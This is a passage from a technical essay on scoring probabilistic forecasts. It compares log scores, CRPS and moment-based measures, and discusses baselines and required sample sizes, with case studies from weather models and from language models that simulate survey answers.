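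A raw log score can be especially misleading when most of the variation is unpredictable. Suppose many people answer a series of questions on a numerical scale. The average answer varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual answers vary around their question's average with a standard deviation of 1.0. All the distributions are normal.

A forecaster who knows the average for each question, but nothing about the individuals, has an expected log score of 1.419 per answer. Another forecaster ignores the questions and always issues the same distribution, with a variance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. Their expected score is 1.462, so the loss is

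½ ln 1.09 = 0.043 nats.

The second forecaster gives the same distribution for every question, yet the score is only 3 percent higher than the first forecaster's. A reader who saw only the score of 1.46 could easily conclude that the forecasts were nearly perfect. The squared error has the same problem, at 1.09 compared with 1.00.

Subtracting each score from the base-rate forecast's score solves this. The constant forecaster's improvement over the base rate is then zero, and the informed forecaster's is 0.043 nats. This is the largest improvement possible without information about individuals, so the evaluator can also express intermediate results as a share of it. For example, a forecaster who moves every question average halfway toward the overall average and reports the correct variance scores 0.011 nats worse than the informed forecaster, and so achieves about 74 percent of the possible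 improvement.

A small difference in nats can still matter a great deal. The informed forecaster would rank the questions perfectly by average answer, while the constant forecaster gives no information about their order. Their log scores per answer are similar because nearly all of the score reflects differences between individuals that neither forecaster can predict.

In Vivalt's comparison, GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Always predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. The second baseline may be slightly too hard to beat, since it uses results that nobody knew when the studies began.

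Some of the error in every forecast came from sampling noise in the studies, which no forecaster could have predicted. Vivalt could subtract this noise for the 538 results with known standard errors. Astra's squared error was 43 percent lower than the average-effect baseline's before the subtraction and 55 percent lower after it, so the noise had made the difference between them look smaller than it was.

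The log score is therefore generally no better than moment measures at detecting regressed means or variances. Pooled checks can miss these faults whichever measure they use, and so can a reader who sees a score without a baseline. But the log score also detects regression in the shape of the forecasts, which moment measures do not.

### Regression in shape

Some forecasters use the same standard distribution shape for every case, even when they have evidence that the shape changes. For example, a forecaster who always issues a bell curve would miss the two peaks on the day of the cold front.

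Suppose each day's temperature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but half the days carry a risk of unusual heat and the other half a risk of unusual cold. On heat-risk days, the temperature is an exponential random variable with a mean of 1, minus 1, so it is usually slightly below average but occasionally far above it. On cold-risk days, the sign is reversed. An informed forecaster knows which kind of day is coming and issues the correct distribution, while a regressed forecaster issues the same bell curve every day.

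The two forecasters have the same Dawid–Sebastiani score every day because their means and variances never differ. An evaluator who uses only these two numbers cannot distinguish them, even by sorting the days by type or adding a baseline. Yet the regressed forecaster loses 0.42 nats, the usual loss from using a bell curve for the exponential wait.

The PIT histogram would show that the bell curve doesn't fit the pooled outcomes. The regressed forecaster could avoid this by always issuing the base-rate distribution, an equal mixture of the two skewed ones. The forecasts would then be auto-calibrated and have the right mean and variance every day, but they would still score 0.22 nats worse than the informed forecaster's.

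## Weather forecasts and simulated survey answers: two tests in practice

In the examples so far, each forecaster had a known fault. Real forecasts can have several faults at once, and an evaluator has to distinguish them using only the forecasts and outcomes. Researchers have faced this problem in weather forecasting, where each forecast has one outcome, and in simulated surveys, where many people answer the same question.

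### A year of forecasts for Heathrow

Jewson (2003), in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, asked whether the spread of an ensemble improves a temperature forecast. The forecasts were for the average temperature at London's Heathrow airport on each day of 2002, up to ten days ahead. They came from a 51-run ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Jewson removed the seasonal cycle and compared four ways of turning the runs into a normal distribution.

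All four use α + βm as the forecast mean, where m is the average of the runs. They differ in the standard deviation they report. In the table, s is the standard deviation among that day's runs, and the Greek letters are constants that Jewson chose by maximizing the likelihood:

| Model | Forecast standard deviation | Result on the log score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | γ, the same every day | Better than the base rate at every range |
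| Spread only | s | Worse than the base rate one and two days ahead |
| Spread scaling | δs | Usually worse than regression |
| Spread regression | γ + δs | Slightly better than regression on the data used for fitting, no better on new data |

The constant β works like a calibration slope for the ensemble mean. It was below 1 for forecasts up to five days ahead, so the raw means were too extreme and the fit pulled them toward the seasonal average. Jewson suggests this is because the ensemble is finite and because its runs resemble one another more than they resemble the real weather. The finite size can explain very little of the damping. With 51 runs, it would justify damping of only about 2 percent even eight to ten days ahead, when the spread among the runs was about as large as the variation in their average.

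Three of the models had indistinguishable root-mean-square errors, and the spread-only model did slightly worse. Their log scores differed because the runs were far too similar at short range. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a forecaster's errors have one of 4. If the forecaster reports a standard deviation of 4, the log score is 0.92 nats better than that of the base-rate forecast. If they report 2, it is only 0.11 better, and if they report 1, it is 5.2 worse, although the means are equally good in all three cases.

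Multiplying the spread by a constant corrects its average size but also magnifies its day-to-day changes, which Jewson calls the spread-inflation problem. Adding γ avoids this. In the resulting model, δ was around 0.6 for most forecast ranges and clearly above zero, so the spread contained information about which days were uncertain. But when Jewson fitted the model on one half of the year and tested it on the other, using the spread brought no improvement.

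The likely reason is that the useful changes in spread were small. Before calibration, the spread typically varied by 20 to 50 percent of its average. Afterward, it varied by little more than the 10 percent that chance alone would produce with 51 runs. A 10 percent error in the standard deviation adds only about 0.01 nats to the negative log-likelihood, so a forecaster who ignored these changes would score almost as well.

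All four models issue normal distributions, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score would have given them the same ranking as the log score. A score based on moments was therefore enough here, provided it included the variance. The result comes from one airport and one year, and ECMWF may have changed its system during that year, so it is weak evidence about the value of ensemble spread today.

### Why squared error smooths the weather map

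Many machine-learning weather models learn by minimizing squared error and produce a single map for each future time. Their maps lose more sharp features the further ahead they forecast. Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi (2025), in *Swift*, attribute this mainly to the squared error, which is minimized by forecasting the average of all the weather that might occur.

Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimeters of rain on exactly one of ten towns, each equally likely. The mean rainfall is 1 millimeter in every town, so the map with the lowest expected squared error shows 1 millimeter of drizzle everywhere, for a total squared error of 81 + 9 × 1 = 90. A map that shows the storm over the wrong town has a total of 200, with 100 from the town where the rain fell and 100 from the town where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A map with no rain at all has a total of only 100.

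The table gives the expected scores per town. For the CRPS, the last row treats many randomly placed storms as an ensemble:

| Forecast | Squared error of one map | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm in every town | 9 | 1.8 |
| No rain anywhere | 10 | 1.0 |
| A 10 mm storm over a random town | 18 | 0.9 |

The two scores rank the forecasts in opposite orders. Squared error penalizes the realistic map twice as much as the blurred one, because a random draw from the correct distribution always has twice the expected squared error of the correct mean.

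The blurred map correctly gives a mean of one millimeter for every town. It is not over-regressed, because correct means should vary less than outcomes. But it shows no spread, so anyone who reads it as a complete forecast will conclude that no town faces heavy rain. At longer forecast ranges, the storm could be in more places, so the correct map of means is even flatter.

Root-mean-square error can't detect this fault, because the blurred map scores best on it. Forecasters use two other checks. The power spectrum measures how much a map varies at each spatial scale, from continents down to single storms, and a blurred map varies too little at the small scales. The frequency bias compares how often the forecasts and the observations exceed a chosen amount of rain. If that amount is 5 millimeters, the blurred maps never exceed it, while the random storms exceed it exactly as often as the observations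 do. But a map of last year's weather could pass both checks, so they can supplement but not replace a score that compares forecasts with outcomes.

### Training on scores for distributions

Stock and colleagues trained a global weather model called Swift in two stages. The first taught it to generate possible weather maps from random noise. The second made pairs of forecasts over as many as eight successive steps and adjusted the model to lower their CRPS. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the penalty is

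½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The last term removes the incentive to blur, because two identical forecasts at the average get no credit for differing from each other.

Swift's humidity maps kept a realistic amount of fine detail, and its forecasts were stable for 75 days. It ran 39 times faster than comparable diffusion models, which build each map in many small steps. With 12 forecasts per ensemble, it was competitive with ECMWF's ensemble on most variables, but its spread was still too small for its errors. The second stage improved the spread at longer ranges but worsened it over the first four days. A proper score is lowest for the correct distribution, but training on it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn that distribution.

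Scoring each location separately also does not test the pattern across locations. An ensemble that gave each of the ten towns an independent 10 percent chance of the storm would have the same CRPS of 0.9, even though 35 percent of its maps would show no storm and 26 percent would show two or more. The log score for the whole map is 2.30 for the forecaster who knows that there will be exactly one storm, but 3.25 for the one who treats the towns as independent.

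Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026) addressed the double penalty directly in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*. Their model, FitzRoy, forecasts rain over the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. After training it to generate realistic rain maps, they rewarded it for maps with a high fractions skill score and a frequency bias close to 1. The fractions skill score compares the forecast and observed shares of each neighborhood that get rain, so a forecast that slightly misplaces a storm still receives some credit.

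FitzRoy's maps had nearly the same power spectrum as radar observations. They predicted heavy rain slightly too often, whereas the US government's blend of weather models predicted it much too rarely, as would happen if blending averages storms that the models put in different places. FitzRoy predicted extreme rain 19 hours ahead for the Texas floods of July 2025, where more than 300 millimeters fell. Individual floods are weak evidence because they were chosen for their impact, but in broader comparisons FitzRoy matched or beat the leading models on most measures.

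A reward for single maps does not encourage a range of forecasts that reflects the actual uncertainty, because its expected value is highest if the model always issues the one map that scores best on average. FitzRoy's rain probabilities come from a separate component that Sener and colleagues trained on the log score. These probabilities matched the observed frequencies at four levels of rainfall.

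### Splitting the log score of a whole map

Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, show how to separate the size of a map's errors from the accuracy of its stated uncertainty. They wanted to forecast a week's average temperature four weeks ahead, but the detailed weather record covers only about 40 years. They therefore used one AI model to simulate about 15,000 years of weather and trained other models on about 11,000 of those years. One was a linear model that describes a temperature map by the strengths of up to 500 spatial patterns.

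Let r be the list of errors in K such patterns. S is the actual covariance matrix of these errors, the average of rrᵀ over new cases, and Σ is the covariance matrix that the forecast predicted. If the forecast is normal, its average log score is

½[K ln 2π + ln det Σ + tr(Σ⁻¹S)],

where det is the determinant and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. Adding and subtracting ln det S + K inside the brackets splits this into an error part and a covariance part:

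½[K ln 2π + ln det S + K] + ½[tr(Σ⁻¹S) − K + ln(det Σ/det S)].

The error part is the score the forecaster would have received with the correct covariance matrix. The covariance part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions with covariances S and Σ, which is zero only if S and Σ are equal. When the forecast is for a single quantity, the covariance part reduces to the penalty for misjudging the overall size of the errors, ½(c − 1 − ln c), where c is S/Σ.

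The error part of the log score ranks models differently from the mean squared error. Suppose the error variance is 100 for a large pattern and 1 for a small one. Reducing the first by 10 percent lowers the total squared error by 10 and the log score by 0.05 nats. Halving the second lowers the total squared error by 0.5 and the log score by 0.35 nats. Most of the 500 patterns are small, so together they affect the log score more than the few large ones that dominate the squared error.

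The covariance part also detects missing correlations. If the errors in two towns each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a forecaster who reports the right variances but treats the towns as independent loses 0.51 nats. Checking each town separately would miss this error. The measure is the Dawid–Sebastiani score extended to many quantities, and because it uses only means and covariances, it cannot detect a distribution with the wrong shape.

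Martin and colleagues used the split to explain why linear models with many patterns scored badly when fitted only to the 40-year record. The models' predicted covariances came from errors on the training data, which were smaller than those on new data. On squared error, the best model fitted to this record alone used only 50 patterns, while the best one that also drew on the simulated years used 350.

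They also tested a setting that pulls forecasts toward the base rate. Their other model can combine its forecast density p(x | today) with its base-rate density p(x) in proportion to

p(x | today)ʷ p(x)¹⁻ʷ.

A weight w of 0 ignores today's weather and a weight of 1 uses it fully. In the running example with signal X, a weight of 0.5 changes the forecast mean from 0.8X to 0.59X and the variance from 0.36 to 0.53. The spread–error ratio is 1.14 at this weight but exactly 1 at weights of 0 and 1, so it doesn't show which of those two is better. The CRPS does, and in week-ahead tests it was lowest at a weight of 1.

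The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of score. In tests on simulated weather four weeks ahead, the trained model had an average CRPS of 1.18 degrees Celsius over land. A baseline that forecast only the long-run average temperature scored 1.70, which makes the model look 31 percent better. A baseline that forecast the long-run distribution of temperatures scored 1.16, slightly better than the model.

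In tests on real weather, the linear model that drew on both sources improved on the base-rate distribution by 2.5 percent over land and 7.4 percent over the oceans. The gain over land was too small to distinguish from chance. After correction for its average bias, ECMWF's ensemble was 0.7 percent worse than the base rate over land and 10.9 percent better over the oceans. Without the correction, it was 19.3 percent worse over land.

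### Wrong averages and narrow answers in simulated surveys

In a simulated survey, a language model answers questions as if it were a person with a given age, income or set of opinions. The answers to a question can have the wrong average or be too similar to one another, and these faults are easy to confuse.

In the earlier survey example, a forecaster who moved every question's average halfway to the overall average lost only 0.011 nats per answer. A simulator that got every average right but halved the standard deviation of the answers would lose 0.81 nats per answer. The log score therefore mostly reflects overconfidence, so an evaluator who wants to detect averages pulled too far toward the overall average should also compare the predicted and actual averages directly.

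### Korean noodles

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished experiment from 2010 that was probably not in the language models' training data. Fifty-two Koreans in their twenties imagined a grocery trip under 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one of three brands of instant noodles. They said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. Ten language models received the same descriptions, along with profiles of the participants.

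For the number of packs, the paper compares distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the answers in one distribution to turn it into the other. One baseline pools all the human answers and predicts that distribution for every promotion. Another predicts, with certainty, the average human answer to each promotion:

| Forecast of quantity | Average error of the mean | Wasserstein distance |
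|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (best mean) | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best distribution) | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Each promotion's exact mean | 0 | 2.67 |

No model beat the pooled distribution. Moon and colleagues conclude that evaluating only means can be "actively misleading", and the last row shows that a forecast can have perfect means and a very poor distribution. But their baseline also had a smaller error on the mean than every model, so comparing the models' errors on the mean with the baseline's would also have exposed their failure.

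They attribute the poor distributions to answers that were too alike, but their figures suggest that wrong means were usually the larger problem. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means. For nine of the ten models, the error of the mean was at least 88 percent as large as the reported distance, so differences in spread or shape accounted for little of it. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose means were fairly good. This comparison is rough, because two models have a reported distance smaller than their error of the mean, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers.

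Means can be wrong without being over-regressed. Gemini's averages correlated with the human averages across promotions at 0.77, so it did respond to the promotions. Its averages must have been at the wrong level or on the wrong scale.

The pooled answers again beat every model at predicting whether people would buy at all. Four models predicted a purchase every time, but about 5 percent of the human answers were refusals, so the log score would be infinite for these models. The paper instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between distributions, which is only 0.025 for these models. The mean determines the distribution for a yes-or-no question, so the same mistake also shows up as an error on the mean.

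The models did much better at predicting brand choice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an average error of 5.5 percentage points in each brand's share, compared with 18 for the pooled baseline. Promotions changed the choice of brand far more than they changed the decision to buy, so a good simulator had more to predict. The pooled baseline had an advantage in all these tests because it included the human answers it was predicting.

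### Experiments on managers' decisions

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. They checked whether the simulated answers reproduced each experiment's main effect, in the same direction and with a p-value below 0.01. The largest Qwen model reproduced the effect in seven of the nine. The researchers also measured the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of simulated and human answers, and found large gaps even for strong models.

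A test for whether an effect exists can miss large errors in its size. In one experiment, people repeatedly forecast the next value in a series, and the researchers measured how much they adjusted each forecast as a share of their previous error. The best share was 0 for a stable series and 0.94 for an unstable one. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted in the stable series and slightly underreacted in the unstable one. GPT-4 averaged 0.16 and 0.33. It passed the test because it erred in the same directions as people, but comparing the averages is enough to show that its adjustments to the unstable series were only about a third as large as theirs.

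Answers that are too similar can even help a simulator pass a replication test, because a significance test divides the difference between groups by a measure of spread. If two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the p-value is typically about 0.16. If a simulator reproduces that difference but halves the standard deviation, the p-value falls to about 0.005, and the simulated effect counts as a successful replication.

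Zhang and colleagues compared variances and found that differences in spread played an important part in the gaps between distributions. An evaluator can therefore detect this fault by applying a moment measure to each experimental condition. At least two groups of people had done each experiment, so the distance between the human groups provides a reference for how close a simulator could reasonably come. Changing the settings that control randomness in a model's answers usually reduced the gap. Asking the model to reason first helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

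### Predicting particular people

A simulator might instead aim to predict how a particular person will answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this on four public datasets by splitting each answer into the average for the question and the person's deviation from that average. Their baseline predicts the average answer of the other participants for everyone. Accuracy is roughly 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale:

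| Dataset | Accuracy of language model | Accuracy of question average | Simulated spread divided by human spread | Variance of deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.99 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 0.49 | 1.8% |

The simulated answers had an accuracy of 75, but the baseline did better in every dataset without using any information about the person. An ordinary measure of average error therefore revealed the fault once it was compared with a baseline. Such comparisons are rare. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers and found only six that compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported this baseline.

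The comparison disadvantages any simulator that deliberately varies its answers, because the double penalty applies to simulated survey answers as well as to storm forecasts. For a normal distribution, a random draw from the correct forecast has an average absolute error about 41 percent larger than that of the correct mean. This disadvantage can't explain the whole result, since the predictions for the Megastudy and SocSci210 came from models set to give their most likely answer every time.

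The remaining differences between people were partly consistent over time. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variance in their deviations was stable. The background information also contained more predictive information than the models used. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.4 percent of the variance, although, unlike the models, it learned from other people's answers to each question.

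The Megastudy shows why narrow spread and over-regressed means need separate checks. The model's answers had 63 percent of the human spread, which made them too similar as a simulated population, but they were still too extreme as predictions of individuals. Their correlation with people's actual deviations was about 0.24, once errors in the question averages were removed, so the best predictions would have had only 24 percent of the human spread. The calibration slope was therefore roughly 0.24/0.63, or 0.4. The predicted means should have differed less from person to person, with the missing spread included as uncertainty about each person.

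In the Megastudy, training a model on human answers widened the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human value, an improvement if only variances are compared. But its average error on the mean answer to each question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, and it became worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions.

All these baselines need human answers to the question being predicted. A new question has none yet, so a simulator that scores worse than the question average could still be useful for new questions. In the Megastudy, the model's averages had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages across questions.

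### Exaggerated differences between groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares the log scores of four language models with those of a baseline on 10 questions from a US survey of social attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. The baseline looks up how people with similar demographics answered, using a separate half of the respondents.

When the models gave a probability for each answer, their log scores on the US survey ranged from 0.84 to 1.03, compared with about 0.81 for the baseline (lower is better). On the international survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.88 and the baseline 1.85 on the same answers. The baseline's scores are needed to see that the models did worse than a lookup table. But the average error of a single predicted answer, measured in steps on the answer scale, was also worse than the baseline's for every model on both surveys, so the log score was not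 needed to find the problem.

Asking for probabilities brought the overall distributions closer to the human ones. On the US survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 when the models gave probabilities and between 0.056 and 0.090 when they gave single answers. The models could therefore describe the population fairly well and still predict individual answers worse than the lookup table did.

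The models also made demographic groups look far more different than they are. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. The simulated share could be higher because the group averages are too far apart (the opposite of over-regression) or because the simulated people within each group answer too much alike.

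The models probably both exaggerated the gaps between groups and understated the variance within them. The gaps were typically two to four times too large. If the models had quadrupled the gaps between group averages but kept the real variance within groups, political views would explain only about 20 percent of the total variance. To reach 67 percent, the variance within groups would also have to fall to about an eighth of its real value. Comparing each group's mean and variance with the human figures would separate the two faults, whereas the share of variance explained combines them.

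These errors would affect decisions. In 50 to 72 percent of cases, the models' simulated answers identified the wrong group as having the strongest opinion on a question.

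## How many outcomes a reliable comparison needs

Every average score comes from a limited record, so luck accounts for part of any difference between two forecasters. The standard error measures the effect of luck as the typical distance between an average over n cases and the value it would approach as n grows. For independent cases, it equals the standard deviation of a single case divided by √n.

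### Noise in a variance and in a score

Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Over 100 days, the average error has a standard error of 0.4 degrees, so a bias of one degree will usually stand out. The variance is harder to estimate. Let κ be the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance. The relative standard error of the estimated variance is then

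√((κ − 1)/n).

Normal errors have κ = 3, so the formula gives √(2/n), or 14 percent with 100 cases. Errors that follow an exponential distribution, as the wait did in earlier examples, have κ = 9, which gives 28 percent with 100 cases. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, κ is infinite, so the formula gives no finite error at any sample size.

The spread–error ratio uses square roots, which halves the relative error. Even so, a perfect forecaster with normal errors and 100 cases can easily get a ratio as low as 0.88 or as high as 1.16.

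The log score is noisy too. If a forecaster always issues the correct normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, so an average over 100 cases has a standard error of 0.07. That is larger than the 0.043 by which ignoring the differences between questions worsened the score in the survey example.

### Comparing scores case by case

Two forecasters who predict the same outcomes share most of their luck, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores. Subtracting one score from the other in each case removes the shared part. In the running example, let the correlation between signal and outcome be any number ρ, so that Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)E. The base-rate forecast's log score minus the best forecast's is

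−½ ln(1 − ρ²) + ½(Y² − E²).

Y² and E² both average 1, so the gap averages −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Each square has variance 2, and their covariance is 2(1 − ρ²), so the gap has variance ¼[2 + 2 − 4(1 − ρ²)] = ρ² and standard deviation ρ.

If the two forecasters had predicted different outcomes, the standard deviation would be 1 whatever the value of ρ. The table shows how many independent outcomes make the average gap equal to two standard errors:

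| Correlation ρ | Average gap in nats | Outcomes needed, same cases | Outcomes needed per forecaster, different cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.511 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 48 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 380 | 9,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,600 | 158,000 |

These numbers are minimums, because if the true gap is two standard errors, the observed gap will be smaller than that in about half of all records. An evaluator needs about twice as many outcomes, or 750 at ρ = 0.2, to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result (80 percent power).

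When one forecast is correct and the other is slightly wrong, the average gap between their negative log-likelihoods is about half the variance of the gap across outcomes. An average gap of g nats therefore needs about 8/g outcomes to reach two standard errors. For a gap of 0.01 nats, that is about 800 outcomes. This helps explain why Jewson could not show, with one year of Heathrow temperatures, that day-to-day changes in ensemble spread were useful.

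The log score has little advantage over squared error when the signal is weak. At ρ = 0.8, the log score needs 10 outcomes and squared error needs 17, but at ρ = 0.2 they need 380 and 390. The log score needs about 23 outcomes to distinguish the exponential wait from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The Dawid–Sebastiani score can't detect this difference in shape with any number of outcomes.

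An evaluator who suspects a particular fault can often find it with fewer outcomes by checking for it directly. Suppose a forecaster shrinks the best means in the running example by 10 percent and reports the correct error variance. The loss is 0.009 nats, so it takes about 900 outcomes to show that the best forecast has the better log score. The calibration slope is 1.11, and it takes only about 225 outcomes to show that it differs from 1. For small faults, a direct check generally needs about a quarter as many outcomes as a comparison of log scores, and it doesn't require a rival forecast. But it will miss any fault the evaluator didn't think to look for.

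Comparing forecasts of yes-or-no events takes a similar number of outcomes. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers an event with a true probability of 50 percent and a forecaster who says 60 percent. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for someone who knows the true probability, but the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 16 percent chance of being ahead. After 400, the expected gap is two standard errors and that chance falls to 2 percent. With the log score, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after about 395 questions.

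MacKay won a departmental forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 soccer World Cup by a margin of 0.002, and attributes the win to luck. A convincing margin would have been about 0.02. Detecting small differences between good forecasters takes many more outcomes. According to a power analysis in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to distinguish agents from the market consensus.

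### Outcomes that are not independent

Weather comes in spells, so consecutive days provide less evidence than the same number of days spaced far apart. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and, as in the earlier example of warm and cold spells, the signal X has a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next. The difference between the two log scores then has a day-to-day correlation of only 0.16, but the evaluator needs 16 days instead of 10. When forecasts for ten days ahead are issued daily, one unexpected storm can also spoil several of them.

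The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to test whether two forecasters are equally accurate, allows for this dependence. Its statistic is

√n × (average gap)/s,

where s² is the estimated variance of the gaps plus twice their covariances with later gaps. Values beyond about ±2 count as significant at the 5 percent level. The test is valid for a fixed sample size, so an evaluator who checks after every outcome and stops at the first significant result will find false differences too often. Waghmare and Ziegel list several alternatives, some of which allow continuous monitoring.

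Survey answers can be dependent as well. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 1.0 for individual answers and 0.3 for question averages. The gain from knowing a question's average depends on how unusual that average is, so it is similar for everyone who answers the question. A thousand answers to one question therefore give about as much evidence about the average gain as one answer to each of 24 questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a simulator distinguishes questions should add questions before adding respondents.

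### Forecasts that differ in the tails

A long record may still contain few informative cases. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows this with the interval score, which for a 99 percent interval is the width plus 200 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. When an outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in width, which was known beforehand, so all the new evidence comes from outcomes that fall outside at least one of the intervals.

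Suppose outcomes are standard normal. One forecaster issues the correct 99% interval, ±2.58, and another issues ±2. The narrower interval has the worse expected score, 7.4 compared with 5.8. But in about one in ten 50-day records, no outcome falls outside ±2. The narrower interval then scores better by 1.15 every day, and because this difference has zero variance, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite.

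Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, the number of misses every valid test needs does not fall as misses become rarer. Moving from 95 to 99 percent intervals can therefore multiply the required number of days by about five. The problem also appears in forecasts of extreme losses for seven stock indices, which Coelho compared over 250-day windows that should each contain only about six losses beyond the stated level. Of the significant results favoring the less cautious model, 18.4 percent contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 percent of those favoring the more cautious model.

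### One extreme outcome

A single outcome can dominate an average log score. In the running example on the temperature scale, suppose the signal is average, the best forecast is "70, give or take 6" and the base-rate forecast is "70, give or take 10". If someone types 170 instead of 70, the best forecast scores 88 nats worse than the base rate on that day, which cancels the advantage it would be expected to accumulate over 173 ordinary days. Under the CRPS, the same error cancels the expected advantage from one ordinary day.

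An extreme outcome can also be genuine, and then the penalty is informative. If outcomes follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom and a forecaster issues a normal distribution, the difference between that forecast's log score and the log score of the true distribution has infinite variance. The two-standard-error rule then fails, because the next extreme outcome may outweigh all the earlier outcomes combined.

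Evaluators sometimes limit such penalties by capping the score, but MacKay warns that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. Suppose the evaluator caps the log score at 4.6, the penalty for an outcome forecast at 1 percent probability. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2 percent chance then expects a penalty of 0.098 for reporting 2 percent and 0.092 for reporting zero. With this cap, anyone who puts the chance below about 2.7 percent does best by reporting zero.

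Trimming, or discarding each forecaster's worst scores, has a similar effect. If the evaluator discards the worst 5 percent, a forecaster who believes the outcome is standard normal does best to put almost all the probability between −1.96 and 1.96. This lowers the average of the remaining scores by about 0.05 nats, although the forecast gives almost no probability to values the forecaster expects one time in 20.

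The score stays proper if forecasters limit the penalty themselves by mixing a small share of the base-rate forecast into their own. If the evaluator does the mixing, forecasters have a reason to adjust their reports to offset it, but the distortion is usually small. For example, if the evaluator mixes in a 1 percent share of a 50 percent base rate, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent should report 70.2 percent.

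It is safer to correct or remove an outcome only when independent evidence, such as a maintenance record for the thermometer, shows that it is wrong, and to do so for every forecaster. The evaluator can also report the average with and without the most influential cases, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on them.

### Log scores from samples and quantiles

The log score needs a density, but many forecasts consist only of simulated outcomes. The analyst then has to build a density from those outcomes, and how the analyst does this can determine how the forecasts rank.

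A fitted normal distribution discards the shape, as noted earlier. Kernel density estimation keeps more of it by placing a small bell curve on each simulated value and averaging the curves. The result depends on their standard deviation h, called the bandwidth. Krüger and colleagues use a standard rule,

h = 1.06 × (standard deviation of the sample) × m^(−1/5),

where m is the number of simulated values.

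The earlier forecast has peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 simulated values, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.55, which increases each peak's standard deviation to 0.74. If the forecast is correct, this widening adds about 0.12 nats to its expected log score, while fitting a normal distribution instead adds 0.72. A rival who supplies an exact density that loses 0.3 nats would therefore rank below this forecaster if the analyst used the kernel method, but above them if the analyst fitted a normal distribution.

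Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) warn in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* that the kernel method is least reliable when the outcome falls outside the sample. Suppose 50 weather-model runs have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the warmest run is 78 and the actual high is 86. If the other runs are well below 78, the same forecast gets a log score of about 14 with the standard bandwidth and about 39 if the analyst halves the bandwidth.

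Some statistical models first simulate sets of parameters, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and then draw an outcome from the distribution that each set implies. For these models, the analyst can average the densities of those distributions instead of using the drawn outcomes, which Krüger and colleagues call the mixture-of-parameters estimator. In their simulation, 50 sets of parameters gave a more accurate log score than the kernel method did with 20,000 simulated outcomes. They also tested the methods on forecasts of US economic growth for 74 quarters, repeating the simulations 16 times, and the mixture-of-parameters scores varied least between repetitions. But the method requires a formula for each density, which an ensemble of weather-model runs doesn't provide.

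The CRPS avoids the problem because it can use the simulated values x₁, …, xₘ directly:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Even if an ensemble's m values come from the correct distribution, the formula's expected result is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/m. An ensemble of 10 runs therefore looks 10 percent worse than the distribution it was drawn from, and one of 50 runs looks 2 percent worse. Replacing m² with m(m − 1) in the formula removes this bias.

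Quantiles require the analyst to assume even more, because they don't specify how the probability beyond the highest one is distributed. Suppose the highest quantile is the 90th percentile. For the forecast "70, give or take 4", a high of 86 has a log score of 10.3 if the analyst assumes a normal tail, but 7.9 with an exponential tail that matches the normal density at the 90th percentile.

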